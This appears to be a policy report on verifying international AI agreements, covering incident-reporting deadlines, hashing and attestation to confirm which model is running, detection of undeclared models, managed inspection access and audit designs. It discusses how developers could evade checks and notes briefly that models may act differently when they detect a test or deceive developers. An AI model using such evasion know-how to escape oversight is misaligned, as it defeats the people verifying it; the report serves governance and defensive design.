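
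A developer has to report if it suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood", even without proof. The first report can be incomplete, so the developer can't delay it because its investigation is unfinished. It then has to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California has a narrower definition of an incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The other grounds are catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer then has 15 days to report the incident. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have allowed only 72 hours, as ZwillGen notes, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027,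 allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that a safety incident has occurred.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 June that one of its AI agents has broken into another country's health insurance portal and copied patients' records. Nobody has died, and the agent did not deceive the developer. Under the EU deadline for a serious breach, the developer would have to report it by 6 June to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under EU law. If the portal belonged to a country outside the EU, the Code's reporting deadlines would not guarantee that the country's government heard about the breach. In California the developer would probably not have to report it.

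Until that government knows about the breach, it cannot fix the security flaw, find out whether anyone else has used it or warn patients. Meanwhile, its computers may automatically delete the logs that would show what the agent did. The company may want to wait until it has finished its investigation, consulted its lawyers or completed a launch that bad publicity could harm. A duty to report "without undue delay" leaves room for all of these reasons, whereas a fixed deadline lets outsiders see whether the company was late. An AI treaty should therefore require a developer to notify the affected government as well as the inspectorate, perhaps within two or three days.

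The start of the reporting period needs to be defined as carefully as its length. If the period begins when the company "becomes aware", a company that keeps poor records can stay unaware for longer. To prevent this, the EU Code has developers follow police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and set up ways to record relevant information before an incident. An inspector could check whether those records exist even if no incident has occurred.

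An incident with one company's model can also be a reason to retest other companies' models. The EU Code treats a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" as a possible ground for a new assessment. A new technique that gets past one developer's filters may well get past another's. But incident reports go to the authorities, so other developers may learn of a problem only from the press. An inspectorate that received every notice could warn them without publishing details that would help an attacker.

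## Can an inspector confirm which model is in use without taking its secrets?

A rule that requires a new test after certain changes works only if inspectors can tell which model a developer is running. They must do this without taking a copy of the weights, because anyone with a copy could run the model without its filters.

Inspectors would have three separate jobs: showing that the model customers use is the one inspectors tested, looking for versions the developer never declared, and judging whether a model gives weapons uplift. Doing one well would help little with the others. For example, inspectors could match every declared model and still know nothing about a copy running in a warehouse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way and finds that many of the tools for it do not exist yet.

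### Matching the running model to the tested one

The simplest tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A standard program reads all of a model's weights and produces a short string of characters. The same weights always give the same string, changing a single weight gives a different one, and nobody can recover the weights from the string. Inspectors could record the string on the day of the test and ask for it again six months later. Like New START's missile identifiers, the string would tie a register entry to one item, but a developer couldn't transfer it to a different model.

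A matching fingerprint proves only that the right file is on the developer's disk, and the chips may be running a different one. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing the fingerprint on the same processor that runs the model, so that nobody can swap the file in between. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because rounding the weights to save memory changes the fingerprint as completely as replacing the model does.

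Attestation, a record that the hardware itself signs, can show a distant inspector what a machine has loaded:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The hardware signs that fingerprint.
4. The inspector checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with the one on file.

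If the loaded software includes the filters and a program that fingerprints the weights, the record can cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this working on machines with several linked processors. Four months earlier, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had called the lack of support for multiple processors the technology's central limitation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encryption slows a small model by less than 7% and a larger one hardly at all.

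Cloud companies already sell this protection, but mainly to customers who worry about the company running the machine. Under a treaty, the machine's owner might be the one cheating, with a government's help and unlimited time alone with the hardware. Ansari points out that researchers repeatedly broke an earlier Intel system of this kind, and says attestation still needs research before a treaty could depend on it. He would settle for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA does with its seals. China also has little reason to trust a record whose signature depends on an American manufacturer's key.

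Inspectors could instead check the model's answers, using a method from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). A model picks each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. If inspectors know the seed, they can feed a recorded conversation through the cleared model on a machine they trust and see whether it would have picked the same tokens.

Rerunning a prompt rarely reproduces the output exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of the sums varies with how busy the machine is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on the same model gave 80 different answers, even with no deliberate randomness. But with a shared random seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. Comparing tokens this way could show almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether a provider had rounded the model's weights to four bits. It was worse at detecting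 a slight change in the randomness setting when the provider and the checker used different chips. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that both sides must use exactly the same procedure for picking tokens, which is difficult because many companies use shortcuts to speed it up.

Suppose a developer secretly sends 1% of its conversations to an undeclared version of its model. If inspectors re-run 300 randomly chosen conversations, and each re-run correctly shows whether the declared version was used, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one diverted conversation. If the developer diverts only one conversation in 10,000, perhaps for a few favoured customers, the chance falls to 3%. A developer could also retrain a model to change only its answers about nerve agents, and nearly every ordinary conversation would still match. Inspectors should therefore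 add some questions about dangerous subjects to the random sample.

The developer must not be able to rewrite its records once it knows which conversations the inspectors want. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and time-stamping everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The developer would later have to produce conversations that match those hashes.

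Re-running answers still requires a copy of the weights on a machine that the inspectors trust. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving mathematically that the developer did a calculation correctly, while revealing nothing else about it. Karvonen and colleagues report that, at the speed of one such system, a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. A small computing cluster guarded by both sides is more realistic, but Baker and colleagues list it among the things that still need to be built.

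| Method | What it can confirm | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | The stored file is the cleared one | Usable now, if inspectors can watch the developer compute it |
| Attestation | The machine loaded the cleared software | On sale to cloud customers, but unproven against a state that owns the machine |
| Re-running sampled answers | The answers came from the cleared model and settings | A free tool exists, which anyone can use on open-weight models |
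| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer did the calculation correctly | Far too slow for large models |

Developers also need these checks themselves, because a company can unintentionally fail to run the model it declared. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

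### Keeping old versions

Suppose someone uses a model in March to plan a chemical attack, and police arrest them in December. By then the developer has replaced the model three times. The register still holds the fingerprint of the March version, but nobody can rebuild a model from a fingerprint. If the developer has deleted the weights, inspectors can't find out whether the March version was more dangerous than the one they cleared.

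An agreement should therefore require developers to keep every version they put into use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about ordinary research, that outsiders can repeat an evaluation only if they still have access to the same model after an update replaces it. The developer would also have to keep the filters, standing instructions, settings and software used to run the model. It can't preserve an outside tool such as a search engine as it was at the time, so some reconstructions will be approximate.

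Archived copies would be cheap to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 15 versions a year would fit on a few hard drives. Security is the bigger problem, because each copy is another one that could be stolen. The developer could keep the copies encrypted and offline, and the inspectorate could hold part of the key.

The duty to keep old versions has to apply before any suspicion arises, because deleting a model takes minutes and, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can have 108 hours before it must let a challenge team in. The retention period should also last years, since the OPCW's investigators published their findings on one Syrian attack nine years after it happened. If a developer can't produce an old version, the agreement could treat that as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may already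 presume the worst when a state refuses to cooperate.

### Looking for versions that nobody declared

Inspectors can't fingerprint a model they don't know about, but every model needs chips to run on. In known data centres, they can compare the work the developer declared with the work the chips could have done. A site with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors' estimates are accurate to within 5%, they would notice a secret training run that used a million chip-hours, but they could miss one that used up to 360,000. Fine-tuning a model on 64 chips for a day takes only 1,536 chip-hours, so they could miss that too.

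Hardware accounting is a check on large training runs, and Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

Sensors can make the accounts more precise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can often detect training that a developer has disguised as ordinary use of a finished model. Some disguises still work, but they waste a lot of computing power. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published figures on how often such methods raise false alarms. An inspectorate would need those figures before it accused anyone.

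Hidden data centres are harder to inspect. States could keep a register of advanced chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants made them in 2023, according to Ansari. They could also check where the chips are by having a trusted server send each chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. Ansari expects software versions of this check to be available fairly soon.

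*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests that states could detect a secret site with computing power equal to 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. That figure rests on a single analysis, and the paper acknowledges that there is little research on how well detection works when a state tries to hide the site. The paper also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other. A few machines could run a stolen or undeclared model for a small group, so hardware accounting could make a large secret programme unlikely but could never show that no undeclared version exists.

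Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nuclear safeguards missed secret sites in Iraq and elsewhere. Inspectors came to rely on tips to find the rest. For AI, the tips could come from staff who report a secret model. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes closer to ready than any new sensor, although a government could limit a project to a few loyal engineers.

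### Judging weapons uplift

Inspectors who know which model is in use must still find out what it can do. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside testers. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it gives to each possible token. White-box access lets testers examine all the model's internal workings and fine-tune it.

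Testers with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, so finding no dangerous ability in an announced inspection is weaker evidence than finding none in testing that looks like ordinary use.

Each higher level of access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure. Testers who work without filters learn how to get past them, and those who assess several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and would reserve white-box access mainly for big jumps in ability or decisions that depend on the result. An inspectorate could adopt that scale for repeat tests, provided someone other than the developer decides which updates are minor.

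### What a host may cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting a place full of secrets. Under managed access, as the OPCW's text of the convention sets out, the host of a challenge inspection may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover equipment and displays, and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
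- have inspectors choose a set number or share of buildings or rooms at random, instead of seeing them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, and may not use secrecy to hide a violation. To meet its duty to offer other proof, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors may not record clearly irrelevant information, and their team can't include anyone from the accusing or accused country.

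For AI, the weights are the easiest secret to handle. A developer could keep them on its machines and offer inspectors a fingerprint, an attestation record and a supervised test instead. The rule against removing the weights should be absolute, because anyone who copies them has the whole product, whereas a chemist who glimpses a reactor learns only part of a process.

A developer could also withhold most of its training data, because the finding depends on what the model can do. If inspectors suspected that the developer had added a collection of virus research to the data, they could check 200 files out of 10,000 at random, or run an agreed search on the developer's own computers and take away only the number of matches. The search is the better option because a random sample would probably miss a small collection.

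Hazardous test results, such as a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a nerve agent, need protection from everyone, including other governments. The convention lets the OPCW keep sensitive photographs and plans locked up at the inspected site, and an AI inspectorate could do the same with transcripts. Its report would give the score, the margin of error and the test conditions. Other states would then have to trust the inspectors more, so the agreement should let a second team with clearance read the originals.

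A developer required to offer other proof in place of access could stage a demonstration on a harmless model just as easily as on the real one. Inspectors should accept a substitute only if they can tie it to the running model, for example by re-running some of that model's answers.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

Managed access relies on inspectors being able to separate the evidence they need from the secrets around it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that often they can't, and that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of openness lets inspectors see enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their government would gain more by exploiting what they saw than by keeping to the deal.

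The two limits depend on what else is in the building. In Iraq, the security office that had concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him. Inspectors had to examine it to confirm that the programmes were over, but the United States was trying to overthrow him and had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits even though it had suspended the programmes by 1996, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection because it didn't want France to find out how few weapons it had in store.

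The INF Treaty shows one way to protect secrets during an inspection. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in American factories on those terms. The two sides settled on a much narrower arrangement. At the Votkinsk factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

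Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This is too optimistic because it assumes that the monitoring side will respond when it detects a violation. North Korea got away with a false declaration even after inspectors had exposed it. But the argument does explain why an innocent state might refuse an inspection, which a shortage of sensors can't explain.

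A leading AI data centre is hard to inspect without exposing secrets, because the same chips may serve paying customers and an intelligence agency and train the next secret model. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs. To check that a run stayed below the agreement's limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this, inspectors would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were.

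Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that detects a hidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking data, and a rival can store that data until its software improves. A government that fears this will hand over less. Its rival is then less certain about compliance, domestic opponents of the deal exploit the doubt, and the rival asks for more access, which revives the original fear.

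In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both *m*, the least information inspectors need, and *M*, the most the host can safely give. The room for agreement grows only if *m* falls further. Suppose inspectors need at least 40 power readings a day to notice a secret run, and the host can safely provide up to 60. New software cuts the inspectors' need to 30. If it also lets a rival learn from 25 readings what used to take 60, no number suits both sides. If the host's safe limit falls only to 55, the room for agreement grows from 20 readings to 25.

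Daley has shown that this can happen, but not that it usually will. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks are a counterexample. Coe and Vaynman credit their success, after similar talks had failed in 1964, to spy satellites, which could count missile silos from orbit without the host's help. Daley's warning is about data that the host must supply and can withhold, so it applies most strongly to attestation records, power readings and traffic logs.

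### Answers that reveal only compliance

The best reply to both arguments is to build more devices like the INF sensor, which reveal only what inspectors need to check compliance with the treaty. For AI, one candidate is an enclave, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. The developer loads its weights, the inspectorate loads its test, and the enclave releases a signed pass or fail result. The inspectors never see the weights, and the developer can't train its next model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites work that already uses enclaves to prove a model's safety scores, with far less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs.

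Running a check inside an enclave and releasing only the result works best for model identity, because whether the weights match the fingerprint on file is a yes-or-no question, and a yes reveals almost nothing else. It works less well for weapons uplift. An enclave can run an automated test, but a trial with volunteers needs people who read the model's answers and act on them. Inspectors also need the transcripts to judge whether the test was a good one, which they can't do from a bare "pass".

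Even pass-or-fail results can reveal secrets if inspectors collect enough of them. If inspectors may choose a new pass mark each time, ten results are enough to identify a model's score among 1,024 possible values. The agreement should therefore fix the pass mark in advance. The dates of the checks would still show a rival how often the developer finishes a new model. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he doubts that it solves the problem for a whole treaty involving a hostile state.

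Both sides also have to trust the device. Engineers could open the INF sensor and see how it worked, but an H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, too many to inspect that way. According to Baker and colleagues, comparing a finished chip with its published design is an unsolved problem. An enclave with a hidden back door would be worse than no enclave, because it would give one side the other's secrets while appearing to protect them.

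Disclosing less makes *M* less of a constraint, so more agreements become possible. Governments would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept and who should rule on ambiguous results. Disclosing less also doesn't help with a model that nobody has loaded into the enclave.

The joint tests that Daley recommends could start with open-weight models, which have no secret weights to steal. Karvonen and colleagues have tried their method on outside companies that offer one such model, Llama 3.1 8B. American and Chinese engineers could run similar tests together, with one team secretly altering the model and the other trying to detect the change. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of their medium-range missiles before inspections of their long-range missiles, which mattered more.

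## Which mix of scheduled and event-driven checks would suit AI models?

Researchers have published several designs for checking AI models, all of which combine standing checks with checks after particular events. The designs differ on whether inspectors should watch the chips, the models or the companies, and on who may order a visit.

### What the designs would check, and when

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start with continuous monitoring. A new inspectorate, organised like the OPCW, would collect data on electricity grids, semiconductor exports and the use of cloud services, plus any readings that companies volunteered. The closest existing system is the test-ban treaty's network of 337 facilities, which looks for signs of nuclear explosions. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities, and would also visit a site after an anomaly in the data or a request from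 a member state. An unusual pattern of computing could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another.

They want the automatic trigger because states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron. Patrons only partly explain why the OPCW has never received a request, but the trigger would also help governments without their own evidence, since the network would supply it. Like any hardware monitoring, however, the network would miss a loosened filter and reveal little about what a model can do.

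Gomes would have the chips themselves produce signed logs of how much computation each training run used. Developers would also declare each model's type and size, the safety tests it had completed, and any limits on where and for what people may use it. A multilateral body would check the logs automatically and hold reviews at set intervals. Four events would lead to closer scrutiny:

- computing patterns that don't match the declared work;
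- a credible report from outside that someone is using a model in breach of the rules;
- a missed report;
- a training run above an agreed size.

The missed report is the most practical of these, because nobody has to interpret it. Gomes proposes a stepped response in which the developer would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring, could then lose its certification, and might finally face export controls and lose access to computing. A chip that missed its regular check-in would lose some of its capabilities but would not shut down at once. This would spare a hospital with a broken connection from a sudden shutdown, but it would also give a cheat more time.

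*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design, a complete treaty text. Its main aim is to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks, so its rules go well beyond weapons uplift. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit several models had already passed by 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. States would update their register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

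Under the draft, the treaty's technical body would also approve in advance a set of small modifications that a developer may make during a training run. The developer would then only have to report each one when making it. An agreement on weapons uplift could treat routine updates the same way, leaving inspectors more time for doubtful updates.

Challenge inspections under the draft would be fast but easy to block. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors can wait up to 108 hours after landing to enter an undeclared site. But the decision needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. Under the chemical convention, neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. Scher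 and colleagues rely more on permanent monitoring and on each country's own intelligence services. These may be enough for known data centres, but challenge inspections are most useful at hidden sites, where there would be no permanent monitoring by inspectors.

The draft would also miss most of the smaller changes that affect how much a model could help someone build weapons, because its limits apply to training and leave runs below 10^22 operations unmonitored. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training.

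*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national regulators. Companies would notify them before large training runs, data centres would report how customers used their chips, and independent testers would examine each leading model before release. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

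Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they have a certified system of regulation. This would give many governments a reason to accept inspection, because they cannot make the chips themselves. It would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China, which is building its own supply chain, though these are the two countries whose models most need checking.

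Brundage and colleagues propose that accredited private auditors examine the whole company, timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review management, security and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings. Of the designs, only this one would reliably detect a changed filter.

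| Design | What inspectors watch | Standing checks | Events that lead to a check | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala network | Computing, through power, chip and cloud data | Continuous monitoring and routine visits to top facilities | Anomalies and requests from states | A new inspectorate, automatically in some cases |
| Signed hardware logs | Training computation, safety tests and limits on use | Automatic logs and reviews at set intervals | Mismatches, outside reports, missed reports and very large runs | A multilateral body |
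| Superintelligence draft | Chips, training runs and research | Continuous monitoring and a chip register every 90 days | New training runs and credible reports about a site | For challenge inspections, the United States and China jointly |
| Company audits | The company, its models and its hardware | Yearly or half-yearly reviews and continuous monitoring | Training runs, releases and incidents | Accredited auditors, within agreed terms |

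Some of these checks would be easier to negotiate than others. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification strength of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on six features that include the number of inspection mechanisms, the depth of access and whether checks happen automatically. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but politics better explained the exceptions. The strongest systems were mostly in agreements between two roughly equal powers.

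Wan and colleagues conclude that AI developers could accept reporting duties and trigger-based checks much more readily than deep access to their systems and training data. Their ranking depends on weights that they chose, and it scores treaties on their provisions, so New START comes second although its inspections stopped in 2020. Still, the finding that pairs of rivals negotiated the strongest checks counts against the multilateral inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who drew on the same database, want. The superintelligence draft offers a possible compromise, in which an international body collects the data and passes all of it to the United States and China to draw their own conclusions.

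### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much outsiders can rely on an audit. Their estimates below are from January 2026. They call the costs very uncertain and say the dates for the upper three levels depend on new investment.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Earliest date |
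|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work and selective reporting of results | Secret training runs and long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
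| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even small hidden training runs and secret copies without filters | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

A level 1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Auditors at that level largely take the company's word for everything they haven't tested. They start verifying that the model they examined is the one in use at level 2, and at level 3 a certificate weakens automatically after a material change. Rechecking a model at level 1 therefore mostly means testing it from the beginning.

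Auditors at the first two levels assume that the company is not deceiving them, whereas arms control inspectors have to allow for deception by governments. Brundage and colleagues designed level 4 partly for agreements between the United States and China, but they considered it infeasible when they wrote. Until that changes, an inspectorate could catch a careless developer much more reliably than a deceptive state. Its audits would still be worthwhile, since a careless developer can also release a dangerous model, but governments should not present them as proof that nobody is cheating.

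### What exists in late 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest existing power. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts, demand access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

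The first of these grounds is close to the IAEA's test for a special inspection. The Commission also has a stronger remedy than the IAEA, because fining a company is much easier than getting the UN Security Council to punish a state. But the Act sets no schedule for these evaluations, so they depend on officials noticing a problem and deciding to act.

Illinois, by contrast, will require annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit suits a company's management and security, but its findings about the models would soon be out of date.

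Some leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could resemble the inspectors who once lived beside missile factories, and with enough access they might learn of a change on the day an engineer makes it. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies have signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. The pledges and the accord are voluntary, so a company could restrict the evaluators' access when a finding became inconvenient.

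Under these measures, the EU has a legal power to test models, Illinois sets a fixed schedule for checks, and companies promise access from inside but decide how much to allow. No single body can learn about every change to a model, test the changed model and stop its use everywhere.

### One year as an illustration

In an invented example, inspectors fully test a model on days 182 and 365 of a year, and an update on day 190 takes it over the limit. A full test always detects the violation.

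| Checks in place | Delay if the developer declares the update | Delay if the developer hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Two full tests a year | 175 days | 175 days |
| A test within 14 days of each declared change | Up to 14 days | Inspectors never find it |
| Both of these | Up to 14 days | 175 days |
| Both, plus random sampling of the versions in use | Up to 14 days | About 135 days on average |

In the last row, inspectors who sample the running versions catch one undeclared update in four, after 14 days. The delay for the other three is 175 days, so the average is 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 175, or about 135 days.

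That average understates how long the dangerous version usually runs, which is the full 175 days in three cases out of four. If sampling caught half of all undeclared updates, the average would fall to about 95 days. Inspectors would have to catch nine in ten to bring it down to 30 days.

Inspectors could instead run four full tests a year. With tests on days 91, 182, 273 and 365, they would find the hidden update after 83 days even without sampling. But that would add two expensive tests a year for every model, including the harmless ones. Sampling is cheaper because inspectors first check only whether the running version is on the register, and would need a new full test only if it wasn't.

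Even a 14-day delay gives a user enough time to mount a cyberattack, so changes that are likely to matter have to be tested before release.

### A mix that could work

The best starting point is to require developers to report every change before it takes effect. Inspectors would agree with each developer on a list of minor changes that it could make at once, and a short automated test would screen the others. If the test gave a worrying result, or if the change was a new base model, the inspectors would repeat the affected parts of the full evaluation before release. The inspectors, not the developer, would decide which changes needed this repeat evaluation.

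Random identity checks would come next. On unpredictable dates, inspectors would compare running versions, including those that only the company's own staff use, with the register. They should do this much more often than they run full tests. These checks could not show that a version was safe, but they would make it risky for the company to leave a change off the register.

Two full tests a year would still be useful even if the developer reported every change. People keep finding better ways to get results from existing models, and Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. A change log wouldn't record this because the developer hasn't changed the model. Scheduled tests are the simplest way to find out whether an unchanged model has become more dangerous in practice.

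Missed reports and gaps in a developer's records would automatically trigger questions. For undeclared models, any member state or the inspectorate should be able to demand a challenge inspection that is as hard to block as one under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

If money is short, the tests before release should come first, because they are the only checks in this mix that can prevent harm as well as discover it. But they cannot detect a hidden update, so even a small inspectorate should keep some money for random checks.

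### AI changes faster than treaties

Governments take years to negotiate a treaty and usually longer to amend it, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection procedures for AI to need continuous revision. Limits on computation would become outdated especially fast. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft calls for a review conference every three years. If the trend continued, by the end of that period a training run at the limit of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as many operations to train at the start.

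The proposed treaty would address this in two ways. It would ban research that makes training more efficient, though that ban would be far harder to verify than a limit on training. It would also keep the technical limits out of the slow amendment process. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a computation limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last 30 days, after which it would need the Executive Council's approval. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an easier procedure for technical changes than for full amendments.

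A 30-day emergency power is worth copying, but it only postpones the political problem, because either the United States or China could refuse to extend the new limit. Limits on results would need fewer changes. If the rule limits how much a model may help volunteers with a stand-in task, it doesn't matter how efficiently the developer trained the model. Inspectors would still have to replace tasks that had leaked or become too easy, but technical staff could do this as routine work, without a new agreement between governments.

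### Too few inspectors

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer working on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. So an AI company could hire away almost anyone the inspectorate had trained. The OPCW loses experienced staff even without that competition, because it limits how long inspectors may serve.

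The workload would also be large. Twenty developers releasing at Anthropic's pace, for example, would produce about 300 versions a year. If a level 1 audit took three weeks, auditing every version would take 900 weeks of work a year, or 20 teams working 45 weeks each. These audits would cost $90 million to $180 million a year at Brundage and colleagues' prices. A level 2 audit of every release, at 13 weeks each, would need about 87 teams. If the short test showed that only one release in ten needed a level 2 audit, nine teams would be enough.

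Belfield expected the task to be manageable because only five to ten of the biggest companies would be able to train leading models, each only once or twice a year. He may have been right about new base models, but Anthropic's releases in the first half of 2026 were much more frequent. Whether an inspectorate can cope therefore depends heavily on how well the short test sorts the releases.

Higher pay and more flexible hiring would help. Many of the best experts own shares in AI companies, so banning all of them might leave too few people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left an AI company could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, while a lead auditor with no shares in the company takes responsibility for the whole audit. But a lead auditor who doesn't understand the technical work may sign whatever the subcontractor writes. For an audit under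 a treaty, a second team should repeat at least part of the work.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

An automatic trigger can send inspectors to the wrong place. Suppose a network monitors 200 data centres, and each sets off a false alarm on one day in 1,000. That comes to 73 false alarms a year. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so if most of those data centres were in one country, false alarms could use up its quota.

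Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating their triggers to later work. This will be difficult because a trigger that rarely gives false alarms will miss more real violations. Gomes warns that overly detailed rules would produce false alarms and costs that drive users towards unmonitored computing.

Inspectors should therefore respond to most alarms by asking for an explanation before they visit. Under the superintelligence draft, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If data centre records explained nine out of ten of the 73 alarms, inspectors would have about seven left to visit. Five days is too long if the suspected change is a missing filter, which a developer could restore in minutes. In such cases inspectors should save a sample of the model's answers as soon as the alarm sounds and ask for the explanation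 afterwards.

The penalties should be less automatic. Scher and colleagues would allow states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities to stop superintelligence, and a faulty power meter should not be able to trigger such an attack. Gomes proposes that restrictions on chips take effect only when several parties have signed the order cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Suspending one model's clearance for a few days while inspectors wait for an answer is mild enough not to need several signatures.

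A developer could also exploit the alarms by repeatedly running harmless jobs that look suspicious until inspectors tire of responding, and then starting a prohibited one. This is another reason to keep random checks, which don't depend on alarms.

### Copied weights cannot be recalled

If inspectors find that a model on a developer's own servers has crossed the limit, the developer can withdraw it the same day. Once others have the weights, a clear finding has much less effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. They concede that governments could not stop people from using the ones with openly released weights, and propose only to prevent large modifications to them.

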